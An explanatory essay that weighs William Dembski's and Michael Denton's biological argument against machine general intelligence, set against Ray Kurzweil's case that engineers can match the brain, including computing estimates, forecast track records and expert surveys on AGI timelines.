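# Can Machines Reach General Intelligence? The Argument from Biology and the Case for Strong AI

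## The dispute and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. People who study the question disagree about whether such a machine is possible, and one long-running form of the disagreement concerns biology. William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher, argues that living organisms differ in kind from machines and that machines will therefore never match human intelligence. His biological argument comes from the biologist Michael Denton. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, holds that intelligence lies in patterns of activity. Evolution built those patterns out of cells, and he thinks engineers can rebuild them in other materials.

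Dembski has doctorates in mathematics (University of Chicago) and philosophy (University of Illinois at Chicago) and a divinity degree from Princeton Theological Seminary, according to the speaker introductions in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), the transcript of an online event. He is best known as a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that undirected natural processes cannot account for some features of living things and that these features point to an intelligent cause. Most biologists reject this view. Denton, a biochemist by training, wrote *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985), a critique of Darwinian theory that many founders of the intelligent design movement read early on. Kurzweil built a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and a synthesizer that re-creates the sound of acoustic instruments, and later became a director of engineering at Google. *Kurzweil's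 Phantasms*, a review in First Things, describes Kurzweil's thesis as a variation on the familiar idea that the brain is a computer and the mind is the program that runs on it.

### How the debate ran

In the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil presented *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, then in press, at one of the technology writer George Gilder's Telecosm conferences, held at Lake Tahoe. Dembski moderated the discussion. The respondents were the philosopher John Searle, Denton, and Thomas Ray, a biologist who had evolved self-copying programs inside a computer. Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that computers understand nothing. Denton spoke about the richness of single neurons and how poorly anyone could model them. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* (2024), Dembski recalls Denton's reply as the most interesting of the day and adds that Kurzweil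 remained confident after all three replies.

Dembski wrote *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), an essay for the religious magazine First Things, in response to the discussion, according to his later account in Mind Matters (2021). Mind Matters is an outlet of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle organisation at the centre of the intelligent design movement. The essay contains little biology. In it, Dembski objects to materialism, the doctrine that only matter exists, because nobody has explained the mind in material terms.

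A book with the same title followed in 2002. Its editor, Jay Richards of the Discovery Institute, collected the critics' essays, including Denton's "Organism and Machine" and a shortened version of Dembski's, and printed Kurzweil's replies. The argument moved online that July, when Kurzweil told an ISCID audience that he saw no clear boundary between biology and non-biology, and nothing in living systems that engineers could not emulate. Dembski, in *The Primacy of the First Person*, objected that patterns mean nothing until someone interprets them, and that Kurzweil had left out the interpreter. In an interview for Evangelicals Now, *Creation questions* (2003), he called Kurzweil's age of spiritual machines "a pipe dream". *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints a longer set of replies that Kurzweil published in 2005, including one to the complaint that machines lack the wholeness of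 living things.

Dembski published his fullest statement, an essay, in early 2024. According to Mind Matters' *William Dembski* (2024), he posted it on his own site, and Evolution News, another Discovery Institute outlet, ran it as a series of shorter pieces. Denton's argument is only part of the essay. Dembski also argues from the amount of data machines need, the narrowness of what each can do, their reliance on fresh human input, and consciousness.

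The charge in the title is theological. An idol, for Dembski, is a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one, and he thinks enthusiasts revere AGI at the expense of humanity and ultimately of God. But he calls the essay "principally a philosophical and scientific critique of AGI", and readers can judge the scientific argument without any interest in idolatry. He also says the idol's power lies in the faith that AGI is attainable, whether or not it is, so someone who thinks AGI is possible might share his worry about worshipping it.

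Dembski's views on evolution are harder to separate from his criticism of Kurzweil, though he has tried. In 2002 he broke Kurzweil's reasoning into seven steps. The first three concern evolution, and he argued against them by making the case for intelligent design. The other four concern the complexity of the brain and the power of patterns. He wrote that these steps make Kurzweil's project suspect even if intelligent design fails.

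### Algorithms, networks and language models

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a device can follow without using judgement. The following algorithm adds 1 to a binary number. Start at the rightmost digit. If it is 1, write 0, move one place to the left and repeat this step; if it is 0 or blank, write 1 and stop. Anyone who applies this to 1011 (eleven) gets 1100 (twelve).

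In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that only follows rules of this sort. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each with a symbol on it, and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Computer scientists generally accept that such a device, with enough tape and time, could carry out any algorithm. Digital computers cannot compute anything that Turing machines cannot.

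The table of rules also doesn't specify what the tape is made of, so the same computation could run on silicon or brass gears. Kurzweil takes this as support for substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of its processes and not on the material that carries them out. Dembski thinks the same fact refutes that view. He imagines a world full of doors that open and close in the order an algorithm prescribes, and finds it absurd that the doors could together enjoy a glass of wine.

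A neural network is an algorithm that loosely resembles nerve tissue, with many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, then adds the results and passes on an output that depends on the total. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so programmers don't write rules for the task. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* traces ChatGPT back to "connectionist" blueprints of the 1950s and 1960s, whose designers saw intelligence as the product of a complex but replicable web of connections.

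A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further, on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and works through problems in steps. LLMs are the systems Dembski most often has in mind in his 2024 writing.

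### Capability and consciousness

"Strong AI" has meant two things in this debate. Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. In the debate around Kurzweil, it also came to mean that machines will equal human ability. Dembski's First Things essay presents strong AI as the position that machine and human intelligence are functionally equivalent, and in 2024 he treats the term, as used in 1998, as the older name for AGI. But a machine could equal human ability without being strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle's argument is compatible with a computer answering every question correctly, but he denies that the computer would understand its answers.

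The dispute involves two separate claims. The capability claim is that machines can do whatever human minds can do, judged by performance. The consciousness claim is that such machines would have experience of their own. *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, from Writings by Ray Kurzweil, records a 2006 debate at MIT between Kurzweil and the computer scientist David Gelernter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew this distinction in his introduction, asking whether we can build conscious machines or only "superintelligent zombies". A zombie in this sense could do whatever a human mind can do but would have no experience.

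Dembski is inconsistent about whether AGI requires consciousness. He defines AGI by cognitive ability, and near the start of the 2024 essay he mentions consciousness, emotion and sensation as further things that machines will lack. Later, after quoting Denton, he puts consciousness at the top of the list of capabilities that AGI must exhibit. Tests of performance could show him wrong if AGI requires only cognitive ability, but not if it also requires consciousness, because a machine could then outperform people at every task and still not count as AGI.

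At least as Dembski reads him, Kurzweil also makes a claim about consciousness, because in the last of the seven steps the right patterns give computers consciousness along with superhuman capacities. In the ISCID chat Kurzweil was more guarded, conceding that he could not know for certain that anyone else was conscious. He expected people to accept nonbiological intelligences as conscious in time, but called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one", meaning that it was about what people will believe and not necessarily about what is true.

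### Three meanings of "machine"

The word "machine" causes more trouble still, because the three men use it differently.

Denton uses "machine" to mean an assembly of independent parts. A gear stays the same when it is taken out of a clock, and the clock is the sum of its gears. He holds that the parts of an organism, by contrast, depend on the whole for what they are.

Dembski's 1999 definition is much wider and counts as a machine any integrated system of physical parts "whose motions and modifications entirely characterize the system". He says it follows that replacing a part with a physically indistinguishable one would leave the machine exactly as it was. Kurzweil took him to be thinking of tidy modules, but Dembski replied that nothing in his essay required them. Under his definition, a system whose parts interact to produce surprising new properties is still a machine as long as nothing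 beyond matter is at work in it.

For Kurzweil, a machine is anything that derives from human design, whatever its material.

Dembski lists crooked-wire antennas among the successes of evolutionary computation. In this technique a program generates random variants of a design, keeps the ones that perform best, and varies those again. The result is a wire bent at odd angles that no engineer drew. Whether it is a machine depends on what the word means. In Denton's sense it is a doubtful case, since the current in any one stretch of wire depends on where all the other stretches lie, and no bend does a job by itself. In Dembski's sense it plainly is a machine, because the physical arrangement of the wire determines everything the antenna does. It is also a machine in Kurzweil's sense, because although nobody chose the shape, people wrote the program and chose the standard of success.

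What we call an antenna matters little, but the meaning of "machine" would matter if biologists one day assembled a living cell from simple chemicals. Kurzweil could call the cell a machine that reproduces itself. Someone using Denton's meaning could reply that a thing whose parts depend on the whole was never a machine. No experiment could then refute the claim that machines cannot do what organisms do, but nothing would follow from it about what engineers can build.

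Dembski's definition of a machine is difficult to reconcile with his later view of organisms. In 1999 he said that the definition covers organisms as well as artifacts, and he attributed people's reluctance to call organisms machines to nineteenth-century Romanticism. He held that something non-physical set humans apart. In 2024 he sided with Denton and wrote that organisms "give no signs of being mechanisms". He could hold both views if he thinks that all living things, not just people, involve more than their physical parts. Denton's examples do not show this by themselves. A newt that regrows a leg does something no aeroplane can do, but it may do so by chemistry alone.

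### The argument from biology in three premises

Neither Denton nor Dembski sets the argument from biology out formally, but it has this shape:

1. Organisms have properties that no machine has.
2. General intelligence depends on those properties.
3. Machines cannot acquire them.

If all three are true, no machine will ever have general intelligence. The conclusion needs every one of them.

Most of what Dembski quotes from Denton supports the first premise. Living things copy themselves, change form as they develop and regenerate from fragments. Denton finds no significant analogue to these abilities "in any machine which has yet been constructed", which limits his claim to machines built so far.

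The second premise gets much less attention, and it cannot hold for every property on Denton's list. People have general intelligence even though they cannot regrow lost limbs, as newts can. A defender of the premise has to identify which property of organisms thinking depends on and explain how. If thinking depends on none of them, a machine might reason as well as any human without being able to heal itself.

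The difficulty with the third premise is the gap between "nobody has built one" and "nobody can". Dembski's claims vary in strength. He opens the 2024 essay by saying there are sound reasons to think AGI "inherently unattainable", but after the long quotation from Denton he concludes only that it will remain "an elusive goal, if not a practical impossibility". In 2002 he had allowed that Kurzweil might turn out to be right, though the prospect did not worry him. A long record of failure could justify the milder conclusion, though one good counterexample would refute it. The stronger conclusion needs a principle that rules AGI out, such as a theorem about computation or a law about living matter.

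If one of its premises is false, the argument from biology does not prove that machines must fall short of the brain. That would not establish Kurzweil's position, because whether machines can match the brain would still be open. A similar argument replaces "general intelligence" with "consciousness" in the second premise and concludes that machines will never have experience. That conclusion is compatible with machines outdoing us at everything.

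## Kurzweil's argument that machines will match the brain

Kurzweil has a positive case for thinking that machines can match the brain, apart from any faults he finds in his critics. It has five steps:

1. The brain does all its work by means of matter and energy.
2. Researchers can discover and describe its methods.
3. Computing power grows exponentially, so cheap computers will eventually do as much calculation as a brain.
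4. Brain research will supply the methods for those computers to run.
5. The same patterns of activity will produce the same abilities in other materials.

He calls the first step capability materialism, the view that matter and energy are enough to account for everything people can do. The view covers only abilities. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that no instrument could detect subjective experience. He also agreed with Lanier that consciousness is the most important question about what exists. A person could therefore be a capability materialist and still believe in souls, as long as souls made no difference to what anyone can do. Dembski thinks that the non-physical part of a person does affect what that person can do.

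In the 2002 ISCID chat, a participant asked about the theory that microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside cells, carry out quantum computing. Kurzweil traced the idea to the physicist Roger Penrose, who hoped to show that machines could not do what minds do. He answered that nobody had found quantum computing in microtubules, or any human ability that required it, and that engineers could build quantum computers too. He could make the last point about any other physical process that turned out to matter for thought. It would fail if thought needed something non-physical, or a physical process that only living matter can sustain, which is what the argument from biology has to show.

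For the second step, Kurzweil relies on the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes, and he told the ISCID audience that routine compression reduces this to about 24 million, half of which describes the brain. An adult brain contains far more information. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 100 trillion connections leads would fill some 460 trillion bytes, over half a million times the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil explains the difference by saying that the genome sets up partly random wiring as the brain grows, and experience then organises it. In a talk published by Terasem, he distinguishes the mature brain, which is vastly complex, from its design.

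This shows at most that the brain's starting point has a short description, which can still be very hard to understand. DNA also does nothing on its own, and the count leaves out whatever the egg cell and the womb contribute.

### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps engineers design the next. Any one technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in twentieth-century computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular shrinking of the transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.

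According to Kurzweil's figures in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a dollar bought seven millionths of a calculation per second in 1939 and now buys half a trillion calculations per second, adjusted for inflation. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half up to 2023, the last year on his graph. (On the radio programme Science Friday he gave the current figure as 135 billion, but the 75-quadrillionfold increase he cited there fits only half a trillion.) The pace has not slowed. According to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing by 2024 as in 2005.

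*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and ignored technologies that did not follow the law. Lanier had made a similar charge, and Kurzweil replied that the trend gets clearer as he adds more devices to the graph. He also limited the law to processing and moving information, and said that transport has levelled off partly because people now meet electronically. This defence is good enough for computing, which is all that the argument about the brain requires, though the trend could still fail at the fifth handover after four successful ones.

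Kurzweil's argument is weaker when he talks about progress in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he says the rate of progress doubles every decade, and infers that a century of progress at today's rate will take only 25 years. He gets 25 by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. With smooth doubling, the answer is 30. Smooth doubling would also give about 14 years' worth of progress in the next ten years, but Next Big Idea Club reports that he predicts 175. Nobody can check any of these figures, because there is no unit for measuring progress.

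### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's best-known estimate for the brain is 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He gave it in 1999 and repeated it in Edge's *The Singularity*. The derivation multiplies three rough numbers. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and each has about 1,000 connections to others. A connection takes about 5 milliseconds to reset, so it can act up to 200 times a second. If each action counts as one calculation, the total is

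10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

The 200 is a ceiling, because most neurons fire far less often than they could. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in 2005 and 10¹⁴ in 2024. The lowest figure is what the multiplication gives if each connection acts about once a second. At half a trillion calculations per dollar, $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which compares with the three estimates as follows:

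| Year of estimate | Calculations per second in a brain | Share that $1,000 of computing supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5% |
| 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 5% |
| 2024 | 10¹⁴ | 500% |

In 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough computing to emulate a brain by 2020. The forecast was wrong by his estimate at the time of how much computing that would take. In 2023, $1,000 still bought only a fortieth of that amount, and at the long-run pace it will not buy enough until about 2031. The forecast was right almost to the year by his lower 2024 estimate, but he adopted that estimate after the deadline had passed.

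If we ignore cost, machines reached these levels long ago. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, from about 2005, puts IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer at 100 trillion (10¹⁴) calculations per second, which equals the 2024 estimate for a brain. Frontier, an American supercomputer, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Blue Gene/L showed no sign of general intelligence, so if the 2024 estimate is about right, it lacked something other than raw computing power.

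All three estimates may be too low, because they treat one signal at a connection as one calculation. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argues that neurons learn even when they do not fire, that proteins inside them process information, and that neurons change which genes they use as they work. Counting these processes could raise the total by several orders of magnitude. Kurzweil said in 2000 that exponential growth would make up for even a billionfold error in about a quarter of a century. But a billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or 45 years if each takes a year and a half. Such an error would only delay the date at which machines match the brain, unless computing stops getting cheaper first.

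### Where the methods would come from

Kurzweil has always insisted that brain-level hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. A computer also needs the right software. In 2001 he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. At those rates, over thirty years programmers would become 32 times as productive, and a dollar would buy about a billion times as much computing power. Ordinary programming could not keep up, so he looked to the brain for the software.

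Kurzweil's main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound. When Watts used the models to process sound before passing it to a speech recogniser, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems had not managed. Kurzweil wanted researchers to model the several hundred other regions, and he expected them to finish within thirty years. They could replace a cluster of neurons with a simpler algorithm that turned the same inputs into the same outputs, so they would not have to copy each neuron.

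### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Kurzweil supports the last step, substrate independence, with the idea of gradual replacement. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with an electronic device that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons still receive the same signals, so the rest of the brain works as usual and the patient behaves no differently. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. The patient ends up with an artificial brain that does everything the old one did.

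Kurzweil told the ISCID audience that this process had already begun. He mentioned cochlear implants and an implant for Parkinson's disease. Everyone regards the people who use them as fully human, and he saw no clear line between these implants and a complete replacement.

The conclusion follows, at least for abilities, if each device does everything its neuron did for the rest of the brain. That is a large assumption, because neurons release chemicals, grow and lose connections, and change internally over minutes and years, and the devices would have to match whatever part of this affects behaviour. Small errors must also not build up over a hundred billion replacements. Existing implants are weak evidence because they don't take over the work of the neurons involved in thinking. A cochlear implant feeds signals to the auditory nerve, and the Parkinson's implant adjusts the activity of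 living tissue.

The missing line proves little as well. No particular hair marks the start of baldness, but bald people still differ from people with hair.

The thought experiment also assumes that the physical brain is all there is to replace. Dembski compares the brain to a text and the mind to its reader. If he is right, a patient with enough artificial neurons might begin to fail at tasks even though every device worked perfectly, which could be tested, at least in principle. No such test could settle whether the patient still had experiences, because behaviour might stay the same while experience faded.

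### Dembski's seven-step reply

Dembski restated Kurzweil's case in 2002 in seven steps of his own and attacked each of them:

1. Overwhelming evidence shows that a purely material evolution produced human beings and their consciousness.
2. The key to that evolution was the Darwinian mechanism of random genetic change and natural selection.
3. The mechanism has a powerful analogue in evolutionary computation.
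4. The complexity of the brain can be quantified, and computers will soon exceed it.
5. Such computers, suitably programmed, will exceed human cognitive capacities.
6. Programming them suitably means giving them the right patterns.
7. Evolutionary computation, neural networks and similar methods will supply those patterns, and consciousness with them.

#### Evolution

Dembski denies that the evidence for a purely material evolution is overwhelming. He points out that the origin of life remains a mystery, as do some later transitions, such as the origin of many-celled animals. He also quotes the molecular biologist James Shapiro and the cell biologist Franklin Harold against the Darwinian mechanism. Both wrote that nobody had given a detailed Darwinian account of how any biochemical system evolved.

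The scientific consensus is that all known living things share common ancestors, and that mutation, natural selection and other natural processes produced their adaptations, including the human brain. Fossils, anatomy and DNA each support this. Scientists have not explained how life began, but that gap doesn't weaken the evidence for what happened afterwards. The two biologists also give Dembski little support, since both accept evolution and Harold's sentence opens by rejecting intelligent design as a matter of principle. They were describing a shortage of step-by-step molecular histories. Researchers have since supplied some of these histories by rebuilding extinct proteins and testing which mutations gave a molecular machine its extra parts.

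Dembski refers readers to his books for the full case against evolution, much of which rests on probability. The Panda's Thumb's *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (2022) objects that such calculations are spurious unless they start from a probability space, which requires a good grasp of the possible outcomes and how likely each is. Nobody has that knowledge for the history of a complex organ.

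Kurzweil's argument does not depend on evolution. If a designer had made the brain, engineers could still study how it works, and the argument's five steps would be just as strong. Evolution does give him a valuable precedent, because if unguided processes made intelligent beings out of ordinary matter, then matter can probably support intelligence without help. A religious believer who accepts evolution might reply that God gives each person a soul separately.

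#### The fitness function

Evolutionary computation depends on a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate design. An engineer designing a spacecraft antenna might have the program simulate each bent wire and score it by signal strength. If she forgets to penalise size, the program may produce an antenna with a strong signal that is too big for the spacecraft. Dembski quotes the psychologist Geoffrey Miller as saying that a fitness function must embody the engineer's common sense as well as her stated goals. Miller adds that no general-purpose genetic algorithm exists, just as no general-purpose engineer does. Dembski concludes that the method succeeds only when an intelligent person has fitted it to the problem. He later developed related ideas into a mathematical argument about the conservation of information.

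Kurzweil had already rejected the plan that Dembski attributes to him. In the Edge essay, he said that no one could set up a huge genetic algorithm and have human-level intelligence evolve by itself. He agreed with Lanier that the search would get stuck in a local minimum, a design better than all similar designs but much worse than some very different one. He intended to combine evolutionary methods with what researchers learned from the brain.

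Modern neural networks provide a better answer. Developers first train a language model by scoring how well it predicts the next word, and that scoring rule contains none of the grammar or chemistry the model learns. People still choose the rule and supply the text, so Dembski is right that the system does not start from nothing, but they need not have the skills the model acquires.

Kurzweil's 2024 book gives an example of a network that outperforms a bad teacher. The network can reach well over 90 percent accuracy even when only 60 percent of its training examples are labeled correctly. If it is learning to read handwritten digits and the errors fall at random, 60 percent of the pictures of an 8 are labeled 8, and only about 4 percent are labeled as each of the other digits. With enough pictures, the network still learns that they are 8s.

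The need for a human designer doesn't undermine Kurzweil's claim that machines will match the brain, because he never suggested that intelligent machines would appear without one.

#### Counting synapses

Dembski thinks counting neurons, or the synapses that connect them, is a crude way to measure the brain. He asks how many chemicals act at a synapse and how many distinct states a computer would have to represent there to capture everything important. He also wonders whether it matters that the brain, unlike a computer, has no fixed clock.

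He is right that the measure is crude, as Kurzweil's own 200-fold revision confirms. On the chemistry, *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reports Kurzweil's reply that serious simulations do capture the intricacies of real neurons, and that a whole brain region is often simpler to model than its neurons. The brain's lack of a clock is less of a problem, because a computer can reproduce events at irregular moments by dividing time finely enough, and Kurzweil estimates that electronic circuits are ten million times as fast as the connections in the brain. Dembski's doubts about "a few more years of Moore's Law" were justified, but they concern how much computing is required, and he needs a different argument to show that no amount would be enough.

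#### Patterns

Dembski accepts the claim about hardware when he turns to the last three steps, and supposes that every brain state corresponds to a state of some computer. He says that spoken words correspond to written words in the same way, but that this does not explain how people communicate. He adds that Mozart and his contemporary Muzio Clementi could each in principle have written any piece the other wrote, yet Mozart was by far the better composer. He went further in the 2003 interview with Evangelicals Now, saying that no evidence connects intelligence or understanding with computation.

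But Kurzweil needs more than a dictionary that matches computer states to brain states. Whenever one brain state leads to another, the computer state matching the first must also lead to the state matching the second. Given the same inputs, such a computer would produce the same outputs as the brain, and a copy of Mozart's brain would write what Mozart would have written. Clementi's brain states did not correspond to Mozart's in this way. Dembski could answer that physical law alone does not determine how brain states follow one another, but that would deny capability materialism, and he would need evidence against it. His further claim, that patterns need a person to interpret them, bears more on consciousness than on ability.

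Dembski also complained that Kurzweil had no detailed, testable proposal for reverse-engineering consciousness. Dembski credited neural networks and evolutionary computation with pattern recognition, wing designs and world-class chess, but had not seen them understand language above the level of a three-year-old or compose a Chopin prelude. That assessment was reasonable in 2002, but the part about language is now out of date. Kurzweil had remarked in Edge in 2001 that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, so a sceptic can always point to something machines still cannot do.

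### Kurzweil's forecasts so far

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, though his dates have varied a little. In 2001 he expected the software around 2030, and in 2002 he gave machines three decades to reach parity with people, which would mean 2032. None of these deadlines has arrived. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he also expects a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, which means that judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. His date for the Singularity, when he thinks people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence, is 2045. AI Impacts traces that date largely to an extrapolation from hardware and a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society.

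EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024) reports that he still saw three obstacles to AGI: models failed to retain earlier parts of long inputs, lacked common sense about how the world works, and missed social cues such as tone of voice.

Machines have improved about as fast as Kurzweil said they would, but mainly because researchers trained very large networks on very large amounts of data. Copying the brain region by region, the route he emphasised, contributed hardly anything. His 2024 book recounts this history. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the Perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections. Five years later Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot solve certain simple problems.

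The best-known case is "exclusive or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b* and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must fire for each input alone, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect when at least one input is on, another can detect when both are, and a third can fire when the first is active and the second is not.

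Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that more layers would help, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Until the 2010s, no one could afford the computing power and data that networks with many layers needed. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar bought rose 2.8 billionfold between 1969 and 2016.

So the third step of his argument mattered most, and the fourth mattered very little. This doesn't undermine his forecast, since he said in 2001 that reverse engineering was not the only route to strong AI. But a machine that reached human level without copying the brain would establish only the capability claim. It would provide little evidence about whether the brain's own patterns can run in silicon.

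### What experts expect

Kurzweil told Science Friday that when he first made his forecast, attendees at a Stanford conference agreed that human-level AI would come, but on average they put it a hundred years away. Opinion has since moved towards him. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* tracks forecasts on the site Metaculus, where the median estimate for AGI was 50 years away as recently as 2020. In February 2026, forecasters there gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than those they had given a year before.

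The most recent expert survey is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Its panel consists of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first round in 2025. The survey asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The system had to be on the market and meet two conditions:

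- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent rather than 50.

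Wording greatly affects such results. The 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. Old forecasts are also hard to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded expert predictions for 32 milestones and found it hard to say when AI had reached some of them. One recent prediction was easy to check. The 2026 panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

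Some leading developers expect AGI sooner. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the odds of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. Demis Hassabis, another founder, has said it may be only years away. Both know more than most people about unreleased systems and work for a company that is trying to build AGI.

Expert opinion is some evidence that AGI is possible, since experts would probably know of any obvious obstacle. It is weak evidence against a theoretical obstacle, which most of them may never have looked for. If Dembski had a proof that machines cannot reach general intelligence, no survey would count against it. The 2026 survey also does not show how much experts doubt that AGI is possible, because the remaining 20 percent covers both AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI never arriving.

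## Denton's argument that organisms are a different kind of thing

Denton looks for such a theoretical obstacle in biology. In his 2002 chapter "Organism and Machine", he grants Kurzweil that strong AI follows if organisms are like machines, but argues that they are not. He describes things that organisms do and machines don't, and traces the difference to the way an organism's parts depend on one another.

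### What organisms can do

The long passage from Denton that Dembski quoted in 2024 begins with replication. Living things from bacteria to elephants copy themselves all the time, and Denton says no machine can do this "even to the slightest degree". Living things also change form, as when one egg cell's descendants become many different kinds of cell. Denton says some of these cells have extensions a hundred thousand times the length of the cell's main body. He asks readers to imagine televisions that duplicate themselves and then turn into another kind of machine.

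Organisms can also regenerate. A newt regrows a lost limb, and some microorganisms regrow completely from a fragment. Denton compares this to chopping a jumbo jet into random pieces and watching each piece become a perfect toy-sized jet. He also cites self-assembly, in which the parts of a cell come together without a builder.

These descriptions are mostly accurate. The single-celled pond organism *Stentor* can regrow from a small piece, but only if the piece contains some of its nucleus. The claim about replication was too strong even in 1998, since Thomas Ray's programs already copied themselves. But they copied only information, inside a computer that people had built. A bacterium can make a whole second body, including the equipment for copying, out of sugar and a few salts.

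### Kant's tree and watch

Denton draws on the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) to explain why machines lack these abilities. Kant describes three ways in which a tree produces itself. It produces other trees of the same kind, and it grows by turning the matter it takes in into its own substance. Its parts also keep each other alive. The tree makes its leaves, but it dies if it loses them repeatedly.

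A wheel in a watch moves other wheels but doesn't make them. A watch doesn't make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. Its parts come from a watchmaker outside it. Kant concludes that a machine has only "moving power", whereas an organism has "formative power", which it passes on to the materials it takes in.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, this contrast rests on two conditions. The first is that the parts are possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition because each wheel's size and position depend on what the whole watch has to do. The second, which only organisms meet, is that the parts produce one another's form. This second condition also connects the abilities on Denton's list, since a body whose parts constantly make one another can remake a lost part, and it reproduces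 if it makes an extra set of all its parts.

Kant's conclusion was more cautious than Denton's. We normally think of causes as running from the parts to the whole. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *design and autonomy* explains that Kant thought we could understand a whole that shapes its parts only by comparing it to a designer's plan, which exists before the parts do. He denied that this comparison shows that anyone designed organisms. In section 75 of the *Critique*, he defends the claim that human minds cannot conceive of certain things being produced without an intention, but not the claim that only an intention could produce them. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain a blade of grass without mentioning purposes, yet he wanted scientists to take mechanical explanation as far as possible. *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* argues that he allowed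 talk of purposes in organisms only as a guide in the search for mechanical explanations.

Denton makes a claim about the world when he calls organic forms "immutable" and "impenetrable". Kant's argument is about the limits of human understanding, so it doesn't support that claim. Kant did write that artificial instruments could never have parts that produce one another. But the only reason he gave is that nature supplies the materials even for human art, which doesn't limit what people could do with those materials.

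The contrast is respectable and has defenders outside the intelligent design movement. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues that organisms serve their own ends while machines serve the ends of their makers and users. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, restate Kant's point in a form that requires no vital force. They call it organisational closure, which means that a system itself produces each part that keeps it going.

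### A protein and a cog

Denton's most detailed example is the protein. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred of them, and it works by folding into a particular shape. Segments that are far apart along the chain can end up side by side in the fold, where they attract or repel one another. Oily segments tend to sit in the middle, away from the surrounding water, but they stay there only if other segments cover them. The shape of each segment therefore depends on the rest of the chain. A short segment usually loses its shape if a chemist cuts it out, whereas a cog keeps its shape when it is taken out of a watch.

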